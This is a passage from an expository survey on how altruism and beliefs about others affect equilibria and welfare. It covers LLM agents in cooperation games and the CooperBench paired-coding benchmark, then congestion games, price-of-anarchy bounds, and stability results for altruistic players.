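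The models' reasoning was mostly about their own points and rarely about the total for both players. They cooperated because they expected the other agent to make the same choice, so the change was in their beliefs. Whether such a belief justifies cooperating is disputed. Under causal decision theory, a player should defect anyway, because her choice doesn't cause the other player's.

Kundu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a new kind of equilibrium. Suppose Ana and Ben both defect, and Ana believes that if she switched to cooperating, Ben would switch too with probability *b*. She expects a payoff of 2*b* from switching and 1 from staying, so she switches if *b* is above one half. The arithmetic is the same as for Alger and Weibull's moralist, but Ana expects to be copied rather than just imagining it. A set of identical strategies is an equilibrium in this sense if no player expects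 to gain by switching, given that each of the others may follow.

For games in which all players have the same role, they proved that each player in such an equilibrium gets at least

(payoff when everyone uses the best common strategy) − *R*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹),

where *n* is the number of players and *R* is the gap between a player's best and worst payoffs. In plain terms, a player's loss can't exceed that gap multiplied by the chance that at least one of the others wouldn't follow. In High-Low, *R* is 2. If *b* is 0.9, each player must get at least 1.8, which rules out Low-Low.

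The guarantee weakens quickly in larger groups. For sixteen students in the minimum-effort game, *R* is $1.20, so even with *b* at 0.95 the bound would allow each student to lose up to 64 cents. If everyone chooses the lowest effort, each loses only 60 cents, so the bound doesn't rule out that outcome.

Some models also relied on the similarity score when it was meaningless. When Kundu and colleagues said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated if it was high, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated it as noise. Wording also affected cooperation. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the agents differed, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero. When the researchers computed real scores from the models' answers to existing tests, average payoffs ranged from 1.02 to 1.73, depending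 on the test. On the hardest test, the models' answers differed so much that they nearly always defected.

### Two agents writing one program

Programming in pairs is closer to how people use these agents. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same software. The agents can exchange messages but can't see each other's copy of the code. The researchers then merge the two versions and run the tests for both features. If the versions can't be merged, both agents fail, so neither gains by getting in the other's way.

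In pairs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent writing both features. MiniMax-M2 also did much worse in pairs, while two Qwen3 models did poorly both alone and in pairs. The leading models could evidently write much of the code, so the additional failures came from dividing the work. In a smaller trial of 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

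Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps messaging each other, which reduced clashes between their edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. One pair carefully agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, but the other had failed to form the right beliefs from this information and carried on as if it had heard nothing. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. These agents had no reason to deceive each other, so losing track of their own work seems a more likely cause than the conflict of interest that a broken promise often suggests between people. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

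Later results are much better. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) reported a new run in which pairs with a shared code repository passed 51% of tasks, compared with 56% for one agent working alone. Teams with a designated leader and a shared task list passed 61% or 62%, depending on the set-up.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went further by letting agents propose rules after repeated mishaps, such as requiring a review whenever someone changes shared code, and having software enforce the rules they adopted. Pairs of agents passed 79% of the CooperBench tasks that remained after the researchers excluded 183 as broken, so the figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones. On 47 tasks where pairs and single agents used the same model, the pairs passed 28 and the single agents 26. The difference is too small to show that pairs are better, but the large loss from working together had disappeared.

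Du and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from enforcement. They gave new teams of GPT-5.6 Terra agents a software project, and gave some of those teams rules that earlier teams had developed. Teams without the rules scored 25% on tests of whether the software behaved correctly. Teams that could read the rules scored 35%, and teams whose software also enforced them scored 41%.

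## Drivers who all try to minimise total travel time

When a team of AI agents does badly, it can be hard to tell whether the agents didn't share the goal or lacked the skill to achieve it. Models of road traffic avoid this problem because we can assume that every driver knows the map and wants the lowest total travel time, then work out which routes the drivers might end up choosing. Their total travel time is sometimes higher than it would be if they were selfish.

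Suppose roads 1 and 2 each take one minute per driver on that road. Ana's short route is road 1, and her long route is road 2 plus a 1.9-minute detour. Ben's short route is road 2, and his long route is road 1 plus a 1.9-minute detour. The table gives Ana's time first, then Ben's.

| | Ben: Short | Ben: Long |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: Short | 1, 1 (total 2) | 2, 3.9 (total 5.9) |
| Ana: Long | 3.9, 2 (total 5.9) | 2.9, 2.9 (total 5.8) |

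If Ana and Ben are selfish, each takes the short route, which is faster whatever the other does. The total is 2 minutes, the lowest possible. If both instead want to minimise the total, both taking the short routes is still an equilibrium, but so is both taking the long ones. If only Ana then switches to her short route, she saves 0.9 minutes but slows Ben by 1 minute, so the total rises from 5.8 to 5.9 minutes. Each stays on the long route to avoid slowing the other, but switching would slow the other only because the other is on a long route too.

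This bad equilibrium is fragile. An altruistic Ana should take the short route if she thinks there is more than a 2.5% chance that Ben will take his, because doing so cuts total travel time by 3.9 minutes if he does and adds only 0.1 minutes if he doesn't. But selfish drivers could never get stuck in this equilibrium.

Partly altruistic drivers minimise

(1 − *a*) × (own time) + *a* × (everyone's total time),

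where *a* is the altruism coefficient. The total includes the driver's own time, so *a* = 1 means caring about everyone equally, like *w* = 1 in Zizzo's model. With a detour of 1.9 minutes, the bad equilibrium exists only if *a* is at least 0.9. In general it exists for detours of up to 1 + *a* minutes, so fully altruistic drivers can get stuck on longer detours than selfish ones.

### The worst case over all road networks

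Traffic is the standard example of a congestion game, in which players choose sets of resources and each resource becomes slower or otherwise worse as more players use it. The game is linear if each road's delay is a fixed time plus a constant multiple of the number of drivers on it. Its price of anarchy is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. Both totals include only the time drivers spend on the road, regardless of how much they care about each other.

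In 2010, Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved that in linear congestion games with a finite number of equally altruistic drivers, the price of anarchy for equilibria without randomising is at most

(5 + 4*a*) / (2 + *a*).

The upper bound on the price of anarchy is 2.5 for selfish drivers and 3 for fully altruistic ones. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) showed in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* that some games reach this bound exactly at every level of altruism.

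In the proof for selfish drivers, we can assume that each road's delay equals its number of drivers, because combinations of such roads can reproduce any linear delay. A road with *x* drivers then adds *x*² to the total travel time.

1. In equilibrium, no driver can save time by switching alone to the route they would take in the best outcome. The equilibrium total, *E*, is therefore at most the sum of the times that drivers would get from such solo switches.
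2. Take a road with *x* drivers in equilibrium and *y* in the best outcome. The *y* drivers would each share it with at most *x* others after switching, so it adds at most *y*(*x* + 1) to that sum.
3. For whole numbers, *y*(*x* + 1) is never more than (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*x*².
4. Adding up all the roads gives *E* ≤ (5/3)*B* + (1/3)*E*, where *B* is the best possible total. So *E* is at most 2.5 times *B*.

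For altruistic drivers, step 1 also counts the delay that a switch would cause others. The two fractions become (5 + 4*a*)/3 and (1 − *a*)/3, and the same algebra gives the general formula. The proof only uses switches by one driver at a time, so it also covers drivers who keep changing routes, as long as each does about as well on average as they would have done on any fixed route.

An example with three fully altruistic drivers shows the worst case. Each has one main road, where the delay in minutes is twice the number of drivers, and one side road, where it equals the number of drivers. If all three stay on their own roads, each takes 3 minutes, for a total of 9. If each instead uses both of the other drivers' main roads and one of their side roads, every main road has two drivers and each driver takes 9 minutes, for a total of 27. A driver who returns to their own roads alone leaves the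 total at 27, so nobody has a reason to switch.

In *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) explain that altruists accept more situations as stable, because they count the harm a switch would do to others as a reason to stay put. Some of these extra equilibria are good and some are bad. In *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, Bilò (2013) found that total travel time in the best equilibrium of a linear game can be up to 1.58 times the minimum when drivers are selfish, but always equals the minimum when they are fully altruistic. Altruism therefore widens the range of possible results in both directions, so it matters more which equilibrium the drivers reach.

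Uneven concern for other drivers can do more harm. Bilò proved that total travel time in the worst equilibrium can be up to 17/3 (about 5.7) times the minimum if drivers care about some people as much as themselves and about others less or not at all. If they care more about others than about themselves, the ratio has no upper limit. In the opening example, if Ana and Ben each cared only about the other's travel time, both taking the long route would be an equilibrium however long the detour was.

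### What the worst case leaves out

Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, points out that the price of anarchy for a family of games is set by the worst game at each level of altruism, which can differ from one level to the next. The three-driver example changes with *a*, since its main roads have delays of 1 + *a* times the number of drivers. The rise from 2.5 to 3 therefore does not mean that a typical group of drivers gets slower as it becomes more altruistic. To learn how altruism affects a particular group, we have to keep the roads fixed and change only *a*.

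Altruism can still do harm on fixed roads, as it does to Ana and Ben. Milchtaich gives another example, in which two drivers choose from the same routes. The best total is 15, and every equilibrium achieves it when *a* is below 0.75. From 0.75 upwards, there is also an equilibrium with a total of 16. That is less than 7% above the best total, far below the worst-case factor of 3.

The most extreme examples also depend on ties. If we lengthen Ana and Ben's detours to 2 minutes, their total travel time when both take the long route is 6 minutes, exactly three times the minimum, and it stays at 6 if only one of them switches. Taking the short route therefore never increases the total, and greatly reduces it if the other driver also takes their short route. Fully altruistic drivers would leave this equilibrium if they had even the slightest doubt that the other would stay on the long route.

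Milchtaich also shows that greater altruism (a higher *a*) never raises the equilibrium total, and that every equilibrium is optimal at *a* = 1, if two conditions hold. First, it must be possible to get from any distribution of drivers over the roads to any other by moving one driver at a time, without traffic on any road ever moving away from its final level. Second, the total travel time added by one more driver on a road must never fall as the road fills up.

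Ana and Ben's roads don't meet the first condition. Roads 1 and 2 have one driver each when Ana and Ben both take the long routes or both take the short ones, but if only one of them switches, one road has two drivers and the other has none.

### Where caring helps and where it makes no difference

Suppose two drivers share a road where the delay in minutes equals the number of drivers, and a second, empty road always takes 2 minutes. Each driver takes 2 minutes, for a total of 4. A selfish driver has no reason to move, since the other road also takes 2 minutes. But if one driver moves, the other takes only 1 minute and the total falls to 3, so a driver with any altruism will move. One driver can achieve the whole improvement alone, whereas Ana and Ben have to switch together.

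If the second road takes 2 + *a* minutes instead, both drivers can stay on the shared road in equilibrium, and their total is 4/(3 + *a*) times the minimum. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that this ratio is the highest possible in any linear game in which each driver picks a single road from the same list. The ratio falls from 4/3 for selfish drivers to 1 for fully altruistic ones. Chen and colleagues found that if half the drivers are fully altruistic and half are selfish, the total is at most 1.2 times the minimum.

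Both conditions are necessary. Bilò reports that if each driver picks a single road but different drivers have different lists, the worst case is again as bad as in the general game. Randomising also removes the benefit. If two altruists each toss a coin to choose between two identical roads, the expected total is 3 instead of 2, and neither can lower it by committing to one road. Chen and colleagues showed that when there are as many roads as drivers, the expected total approaches twice the minimum as the number of drivers grows, however altruistic they are.

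In another class of games, the level of altruism has no effect on the worst case. Suppose Ana can open a clinic in town 1 or town 2 and earns 1 either way. Ben can open one in town 1 or do nothing, and he earns 1 only if he opens it while Ana is in town 2. Welfare is the number of towns with a clinic. If Ana is in town 1 and Ben does nothing, one town has a clinic. Neither can increase their own earnings or the number of towns covered by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium whether they are selfish or altruistic. To cover both towns, Ana would have to move to town 2 and Ben would have to open a clinic in town 1.

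This is a valid utility game, which means that welfare depends on which resources the players cover between them, extra resources add less and less, and each player earns at least what they add to welfare. Chen and colleagues proved that if extra resources never reduce welfare, the best outcome has at most twice the welfare of the worst equilibrium, and that this bound is the same for every mix of selfish and altruistic players.

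Altruism does the most damage when people split the cost of a shared facility. Suppose ten people can share a facility that costs 1 in total or another that costs 10. If all ten use the expensive one, each pays 1, and a selfish person gains nothing by switching alone, since they would pay 1 for the cheap one. An altruist has a reason to stay, because switching alone would raise the group's total cost from 10 to 11. With *n* people and altruism level *a*, the worst equilibrium costs *n*/(1 − *a*) times the minimum, a ratio that grows without limit as *a* approaches 1.

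### Very many small drivers

Ana and Ben get stuck partly because each of them is half of the traffic. The outcome changes if each is replaced by a crowd of tiny drivers who together cause as much congestion as the driver they replace. If everyone is taking the long route and a fraction *s* of Ana's crowd switches to the short one, congestion adds 2*s*² to total travel time, but avoiding the detour saves 1.9*s*. For a small group the saving is larger, so altruists switch and the bad equilibrium disappears. Splitting each driver into two half-sized ones would be enough, because when one half switches, congestion adds 0.5 and the shorter route saves 0.95.

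In models where each driver is a tiny share of the traffic, altruists consider their own delay plus the extra delay they impose on everyone else. Chen and colleagues proved that if all drivers are equally altruistic and delays are linear, the price of anarchy is at most 4/(3 + 2*a* − *a*²), a bound that falls as the level of altruism, *a*, rises. Milchtaich similarly showed that when the roads are fixed, more altruism never raises total travel time in such models.

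The table compares the worst cases at three levels of altruism. Except in the second row, the figures are prices of anarchy for equilibria in which players don't randomise.

| Type of game | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear delays, finite number of drivers | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| The same games, best equilibrium instead of worst | 1.58 | 1.22 | 1 |
| Linear delays, each driver picks one road from the same list | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
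| Linear delays, very many small drivers | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Ten people sharing the cost of facilities | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| Valid utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Real traffic has thousands of drivers, so the small-driver model seems more relevant to it. The finite model suits cases where a few parties each control a large share of the load and can't divide it. In 2014, Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study of which pattern is more common.

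### Half altruists and half commuters

The favourable result for drivers who each make up a negligible share of traffic assumes that everyone is equally altruistic. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies traffic in which some drivers are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, such as a fleet of self-driving cars sharing the roads with human commuters.

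Drivers can coordinate badly even with only three parallel roads. Road 1 always takes 2 minutes and road 3 always takes 1. Road 2 takes 2*x* minutes, where *x* is the fraction of traffic on it. Half the drivers can use only roads 1 and 2, and the other half can use all three.

If everyone is selfish, the restricted half takes road 2 and the other half takes road 3. Every trip takes 1 minute, which is the best possible average. Suppose the restricted drivers become altruists. If they all move to road 1 and the selfish drivers fill road 2, nobody has a reason to switch. A selfish driver takes 1 minute on road 2 and would take 1 minute on road 3. An altruist who joined road 2 would take 1 minute and add another minute in total to the other drivers' trips, which is no better than taking 2 minutes on road 1. The average trip now takes 1.5 minutes, because the altruists take twice as long as before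 and the selfish drivers still take 1 minute.

The altruists go wrong by treating the selfish drivers' routes as fixed. If the altruists returned to road 2, the selfish drivers could all move to road 3 at no loss. A planner who controlled the altruistic cars and anticipated this response would send them to road 2.

Brown proved that in series-parallel networks (roads joined end to end or side by side) with linear delays, mixing selfish and altruistic drivers can raise total travel time to 1.5 times its all-selfish level, but no higher. Part of the reason is that when some drivers become altruistic, those who stay selfish never take longer as a group, and the altruists take at most twice as long as before. If a quarter of drivers are altruists, the total can therefore rise by at most 25%. The potential harm is greatest with an even split, and there is none when all drivers are of one type.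 Steeper delays increase it, and if delays can rise with the fourth power of traffic, an even split can triple the total.

The paper's title compares this harm with the price of anarchy for selfish drivers, which is 4/3 for linear delays. With such delays, mixed traffic exceeds that figure in Brown's result only when altruists make up between one third and two thirds of drivers. The comparison is also between worst cases from different networks. In the three-road example, the selfish drivers were already doing as well as possible.

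The result also applies to tolls. A toll equal to the cost of the delay a driver imposes on others gives selfish drivers the same incentives as altruists. If half of the drivers ignore the toll, the other half can end up like the altruists on road 1.

Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, reached the opposite conclusion for many of the same networks. They proved that, on these networks, replacing selfish drivers with altruists never raises total travel time if both types of driver can use every route and can combine connecting roads in any way the map allows.

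The three-road example breaks the first condition, because altruists can't use road 3. If they could, they would choose it over road 1. Hill and Brown also give an example that breaks only the second condition. Drivers can use a bypass or go through a junction with two roads in and two roads out, but a rule forbids one of the four ways through the junction. The total travel time is 4 when everyone is selfish and 5 when half the drivers become altruists. The two papers are therefore consistent, since they differ in which routes drivers may use. The 2024 guarantee would not cover a city that gave automated cars their own restricted set of streets.

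The guarantee also requires each driver to be a very small part of the traffic. Milchtaich describes a series-parallel network on which two fully altruistic drivers, with every route open to both, can get stuck at a total travel time above the minimum. The trip has two stages, each with a fast road and a slow one. A driver alone on a road takes 1 unit of time if it is fast and 3 if it is slow, while a bypass around both stages takes 5. If each driver takes one fast road and one slow road, without sharing any, the total is 8. They could reduce it to 7 if one took both fast roads and the other took the bypass. But if one driver moves to the bypass alone, the total rises to 9, and any other switch by a single driver raises it above 9.

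### Altruists in a large prisoner's dilemma

In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) looked for similar harm outside traffic. In their model a large population plays a game with two strategies, and each person's payoff depends on how many others choose each one. Some people are selfish, while the rest choose whichever strategy would raise average welfare if slightly more people used it. Altruistic perversity occurs when an equilibrium with altruists has lower welfare than the best equilibrium without them.

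Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 21 and mutual defection gives each 20. If only one player defects, the defector gets 22 and the cooperator gets 1. Selfish people all defect and get 20. The first few cooperators lower welfare, because a cooperator and a defector get 23 between them while two defectors get 40. Average welfare falls to a minimum of about 16 when about 47% of the population cooperates, then rises. If there are enough altruists, this minimum is an equilibrium, because a small change in either direction barely affects welfare. Hill and colleagues therefore report a 20% loss.

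That equilibrium is implausible because it is unstable. If slightly more people cooperated, every altruist would want to cooperate, and if slightly fewer did, every altruist would want to defect. But the same game also has a more stable equilibrium. Suppose 60% of people are altruists who all cooperate, while the selfish 40% defect. Average welfare is about 16.3, and any altruist defecting alone would lower it further. The altruists could raise it to 20 by all defecting together, but none has a reason to go first. With these payoffs, this can happen whenever altruists make up between about 47% and 94% of the population.

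Hill and colleagues proved that altruistic perversity requires a welfare curve of this shape, in which each additional cooperator does more good, or less harm, than the one before. It also requires enough altruists. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the curve bends the other way. Even the first cooperator raises welfare, so altruists always cooperate, and adding more of them always helps.

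## Firms and contributors who care more about each other and end up worse off

Unlike drivers choosing a route, firms and donors can adjust how much they produce or give by small amounts. A small rise in altruism can therefore shift an existing equilibrium slightly, and in some games the shift leaves every player worse off. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, found that whether players gain or lose depends largely on whether the equilibrium is stable.

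His players, like the partly altruistic drivers, maximise a weighted sum:

(1 − *r*) × (own payoff) + *r* × (social payoff),

where *r* is the altruism coefficient, which is the same for everyone. The social payoff can be any quantity that depends on what the players do, such as the sum of their payoffs or the amount of a public good. If it is the sum and there are two players, each maximises their own payoff plus *r* times the other's, as in Zizzo's model. A negative *r* means spite. As in the traffic models, welfare counts only material payoffs, such as a firm's profit.

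### Two firms that produce too much

Two firms make the same product at no cost, and each chooses how much to produce. If their total output is *Q*, the price is

[(*Q* + 0.4) × ln(*Q* + 1.4)]^(−3/2),

which falls steeply at first and then levels off. When *r* is close to 0, there are exactly two equilibria, and the firms produce equal amounts in both. Solving for them at three levels of altruism gives the following figures for each firm.

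| *r* | Lower-output equilibrium: output | Profit | Higher-output equilibrium: output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.74 | 0.114 | 2.50 | 0.079 |
| 0 | 1.26 | 0.159 | 3.89 | 0.050 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.268 | 13.4 | 0.015 |

At the lower-output equilibrium, altruism raises profits and spite lowers them, as one would expect. At the higher-output equilibrium, a little altruism cuts profits by more than two thirds, and a tiny amount of spite raises them by more than half. (These figures leave out the customers, who prefer high output and low prices.)

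The result is odd because an altruistic firm always wants to produce less than a selfish one would against the same rival, since extra output lowers the rival's price. The outcome depends on how strongly each firm reacts to the other. Suppose that near the lower equilibrium, a firm's best output is half its rival's plus 1, so both produce 2. If altruism lowers each firm's best output by 0.1, both produce 1.8 in the new equilibrium. Near the higher equilibrium, suppose a firm's best output is twice its rival's minus 4, so both produce 4. With the same 0.1 reduction, an equilibrium has to satisfy *x* = 2*x* − 4.1, so both produce 4.1.

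But if two firms producing 4 each became slightly altruistic, they wouldn't move to 4.1. Each would cut its output to 3.9, then to 3.7 in response to the other's cut, and so on towards the lower equilibrium, where profits are higher. The fall in profits therefore comes from comparing two pairs of firms, each at its own higher equilibrium, not from following one pair as its firms come to care more about each other.

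The effect also depends on the unusual shape of the price curve. Milchtaich proved that altruism can't lower equilibrium profits, and spite can't raise them, if each extra unit of total output adds less to the firms' combined revenue than the one before, or subtracts more. His example doesn't meet this condition, because combined revenue shrinks towards zero as output grows, so the losses from extra units must eventually get smaller.

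### Giving less to a project that everyone values more

In the second example, each person in a very large population has one unit of money and gives some part of it to a common project. If the average contribution is *y*, everyone receives 2*y* + *y*²/2 from the project, regardless of their own contribution. (Milchtaich leaves the formula open, and this is a simple case.) An extra unit of contributions adds 2 + *y*, which is always more than it costs, so the population does best if everyone gives everything. Selfish people give nothing, because one person's gift has no noticeable effect on what that person receives.

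The social payoff here is the amount the project produces. An altruist counts the rate at which a contribution increases it, even though each contribution is tiny. Giving one more unit therefore has a value of *r*(2 + *y*) to the altruist and a cost of 1 − *r*. People are willing to give an intermediate amount only if the two are equal, which means

2 + *y* = 1/*r* − 1, or *y* = 1/*r* − 3.

As *r* rises, this *y* falls. The table compares it with a project that has diminishing returns and produces 3*y* − *y*²/2.

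| *r* | Increasing returns: average contribution | Average payoff | Diminishing returns: average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

With increasing returns, the people who care most about the project give the least to it. Hill and colleagues found that this kind of curvature is necessary for altruists to lower welfare in games with two strategies.

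This equilibrium is unstable, however. At *r* = 0.30, the cost of giving is 0.70. If the average contribution rises from 0.33 to 0.40, the value of giving becomes 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72, so everyone wants to give more. If the average falls to 0.30, the value is 0.69 and everyone wants to give less. Contributions therefore keep moving away from 0.33 until they reach one of two other equilibria, where everyone gives nothing or everyone gives everything. Giving nothing is an equilibrium when *r* is at most 1/3, and giving everything is one when *r* is at least 1/4.

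The middle equilibrium is a tipping point. When *r* rises from 0.28 to 0.32, the average contribution needed to start a climb towards full giving falls from 0.57 to 0.13. When *r* is above 1/3, the tipping point disappears and full giving is the only equilibrium. With diminishing returns, the equilibrium contribution rises with *r* instead. The population stays near this equilibrium because if contributions rise above it, an additional contribution achieves less and people cut back.

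The same effect occurs in the stag hunt. When a hare is worth 3 and a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, selfish hunters have an equilibrium in which each hunts the stag with probability 3/4 and expects 3. If each also counts the other's payoff with weight *r*, the probability becomes 3/(4 + 4*r*). At *r* = 1 it is 3/8, and each hunter expects only 2.44 because their choices fail to match more often. But an altruistic hunter will also hunt the stag if the other is at least 3/8 likely to do so, while a selfish hunter needs 3/4, so altruists more easily reach the equilibrium in which both hunt the stag.

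### The link between stability and welfare

To test an equilibrium for stability, Milchtaich imagines the players switching one after another to some nearby strategy. The first to switch can't gain, by the definition of equilibrium, but later ones might because others have already switched. The equilibrium strategy is stable if, for every nearby alternative, the switchers lose on average, and "definitely unstable" if they gain on average. The test depends only on incentives, so it needs no assumption about how players adjust over time.

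His main theorem covers games in which all players have the same role and the equilibrium changes continuously as *r* rises. The social payoff rises if the strategies are stable throughout and falls if they are definitely unstable throughout.

The proof compares the strategy that players use at altruism level *r* with the one they use at a slightly higher level, *s*. Suppose the players switch, one at a time, from the first strategy to the second. Let *G* be the sum of the gains that players make in their own payoffs at the moment they switch, and let *F* be the total change in the social payoff.

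1. If the first strategy is stable at level *r*, switching away from it loses on average, so (1 − *r*)*G* + *rF* is negative.
2. If the second strategy is stable at level *s*, switching back would also lose, so (1 − *s*)*G* + *sF* is positive.
3. Moving some weight from *G* to *F* has turned a negative number into a positive one. *F* must therefore be larger than *G*, and it must be positive.

With definitely unstable strategies, both inequalities reverse and *F* is negative. A larger change in altruism can be split into small steps, and the same argument applies to each.

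Milchtaich also shows that, in games with finitely many actions, a strategy is stable among altruists with coefficient *r* exactly when no nearby strategy would give a player a higher material payoff if the opponent copied it with probability *r*. A stable equilibrium among altruists therefore meets a test much like the one Alger and Weibull's moralists use to judge their own strategies.

### A single equilibrium that gets worse

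In the examples so far, players at the bad equilibrium had a better one available. Altruism can also lower payoffs in a game with only one equilibrium, as Milchtaich shows with a version of rock-scissors-paper. Ties give a payoff of zero, and the other payoffs are as follows.

| | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Rock beats scissors | 3 | −6 |
| Scissors beats paper | 2 | −3 |
| Paper beats rock | 1 | −2 |

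For any *r* between −1 and 0.5, both players randomise over all three choices in equilibrium. Selfish players lose 0.411 a round on average, and players with *r* = 0.4 lose 0.437. The difference is small, but no better equilibrium exists for either value of *r*.

The equilibrium is unstable because every win takes more from the loser than it gives to the winner, which makes ties valuable. If one player starts to favour rock a little, the other does better by leaning the same way than by sticking to the equilibrium mix. Reversing all the signs produces a game in which the winner gains more than the loser loses. The equilibrium probabilities stay the same, but the equilibrium is now stable. As *r* rises from 0 to 0.4, the average payoff rises from 0.411 to 0.437.

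Enough altruism helps even in the bad version. Once *r* reaches 0.5, always showing rock becomes an equilibrium with a payoff of 0, because a player who switched to paper would win 1 but the other player would lose 2. The effect of altruism can also reverse without a new equilibrium appearing. In one of Milchtaich's four-strategy games, the equilibrium payoff falls until *r* is about 0.58 and then rises.

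### Whether players would stay at an unstable equilibrium

The theorem is reassuring if players rarely end up at unstable equilibria. In the two-firm example, each firm would have to expect its rival to produce exactly the equilibrium amount. A small mistake by either firm would lead to larger and larger adjustments. Contributors at the tipping point are in a similar position. Someone who observed such firms or contributors over time would probably never see altruism cause the harm shown in the tables.

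Natural selection gives animal populations a stronger safeguard. In kin selection theory, it favours animals that act as if they weighted their relatives' reproductive success by *r*, which is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings. Milchtaich points out that a strategy must be stable in his sense if no mutant can invade a population that uses it. Close relatives are therefore unlikely to do worse in equilibrium than slightly more distant ones would in the same game.

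Other kinds of adjustment offer less protection. Under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of learning and evolution, strategies that earn more than the average become more common. Milchtaich gives a third version of rock-scissors-paper, in which the equilibrium is neither stable nor definitely unstable by his test. Under the replicator dynamics, the population settles at this equilibrium from any starting mix of all three choices, yet the average payoff players actually receive falls by almost half, from 0.069 to 0.038, as altruism (*r*) rises from 0 to 0.4. So knowing that a population returns to an equilibrium after a disturbance isn't enough to tell whether altruism will lower payoffs. We also have to know whether the equilibrium passes the stricter test based on incentives.

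In some games, every equilibrium passes this test. Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, study two lobbyists competing for a prize worth 1. If one spends *x* and the other *y*, the first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). Selfish lobbyists each spend 1/4, so each has an expected payoff of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. If each lobbyist instead gives the other's payoff a weight of *r*, they mind losing less, because the other then gets the prize. This effectively shrinks the prize to 1 − *r*, so each spends only (1 − *r*)/4. As *r* rises from 0 to 1, each lobbyist's own expected payoff rises steadily from 1/4 to 1/2. The paper also finds that altruism helps when one lobbyist has higher costs than the other, and when neither is sure which of two politicians has the power to decide.

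The link between stability and welfare extends to players with different roles if they choose from a continuous range of strategies. (The 2012 paper states this theorem with the directions reversed, but its proof and the later paper have them right.) The theorem does not cover most games with only a few strategies, where altruism leaves behaviour unchanged up to a certain point and then changes it abruptly.

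### Too kind to refuse, too selfish to hold back

Such abrupt changes can lower welfare even when the players wouldn't drift away from the equilibrium. Corts (2006), in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, gives two reasons why altruism doesn't always raise total welfare. First, altruism can create coordination problems that selfish players don't have, as it did for Ana and Ben on their two roads. Second, even without a coordination problem, players who care about each other, but care more about themselves, can end up with lower total welfare than selfish players.

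A game between Ana, who owns a farm, and Ben, who works on it, can illustrate both arguments, though Corts uses his own model. Ana decides whether to give Ben an allowance, and Ben decides whether to work or idle. The allowance costs Ana 1. It is worth 3 to Ben if he works and 9 if he idles, because he then has free time to enjoy it.

| | Ben: Work | Ben: Idle |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: No allowance | 10, 2 | 1, 1 |
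| Ana: Allowance | 9, 5 | 0, 10 |

If both are selfish, Ana never pays the allowance, so Ben works and the total is 12. Now suppose each gives the other's payoff half the weight of their own. Ana pays the allowance whatever Ben does, because he always gains more than twice what she loses. Once he has it, idling raises his payoff by 5 and lowers Ana's by 9. He counts her loss as 4.5, so he idles, and the total falls to 10 in the only equilibrium.

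| Altruism coefficient *r* | Equilibria without randomising | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/9 | No allowance, Work | 12 |
| 1/9 to 1/3 | No allowance, Work; or Allowance, Idle | 12 or 10 |
| 1/3 to 5/9 | Allowance, Idle | 10 |
| Above 5/9 | Allowance, Work | 14 |

When *r* is between 1/9 and 1/3, Ana and Ben face the kind of problem in Corts's first argument. They have two equilibria, one with a lower total than the other, whereas selfish players have only the better one. When *r* is between 1/3 and 5/9, they face the kind of problem in the second argument. Ana is altruistic enough to pay the allowance, but Ben isn't altruistic enough to keep working once he has it. When *r* is above 5/9, they get the best total available.

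At *r* = ½, each player would lose by deviating even with a small doubt about what the other will do, so this bad outcome is much more robust than those in Milchtaich's examples. Players halfway between selfishness and full altruism can therefore have a lower total payoff than selfish players. Ben's payoff rises from 2 to 10 and Ana's falls from 10 to 0, so calling this a loss in welfare assumes that a unit of payoff counts equally for both.

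### Players who affect each other only through their happiness

In all of these games, players affect each other's material payoffs directly. Ben's idleness harms Ana's farm whether or not she cares about him. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, study games without this direct effect, where a player's payoff depends on that player's own action and on the others' payoffs, but not on how the others got them. They prove that, under some conditions, every equilibrium of such a game is Pareto-optimal, whether the players love each other, hate each other or do some of both.

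Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between an evening worth 3 to themselves and one worth 0, and each also gains half of the other's total happiness. If both choose 3, each has a happiness of 6, since 6 = 3 + ½ × 6. If Ana chooses 0 and Ben chooses 3, she gets 2 and he gets 4. Each does best by choosing 3, which is also best for the other.

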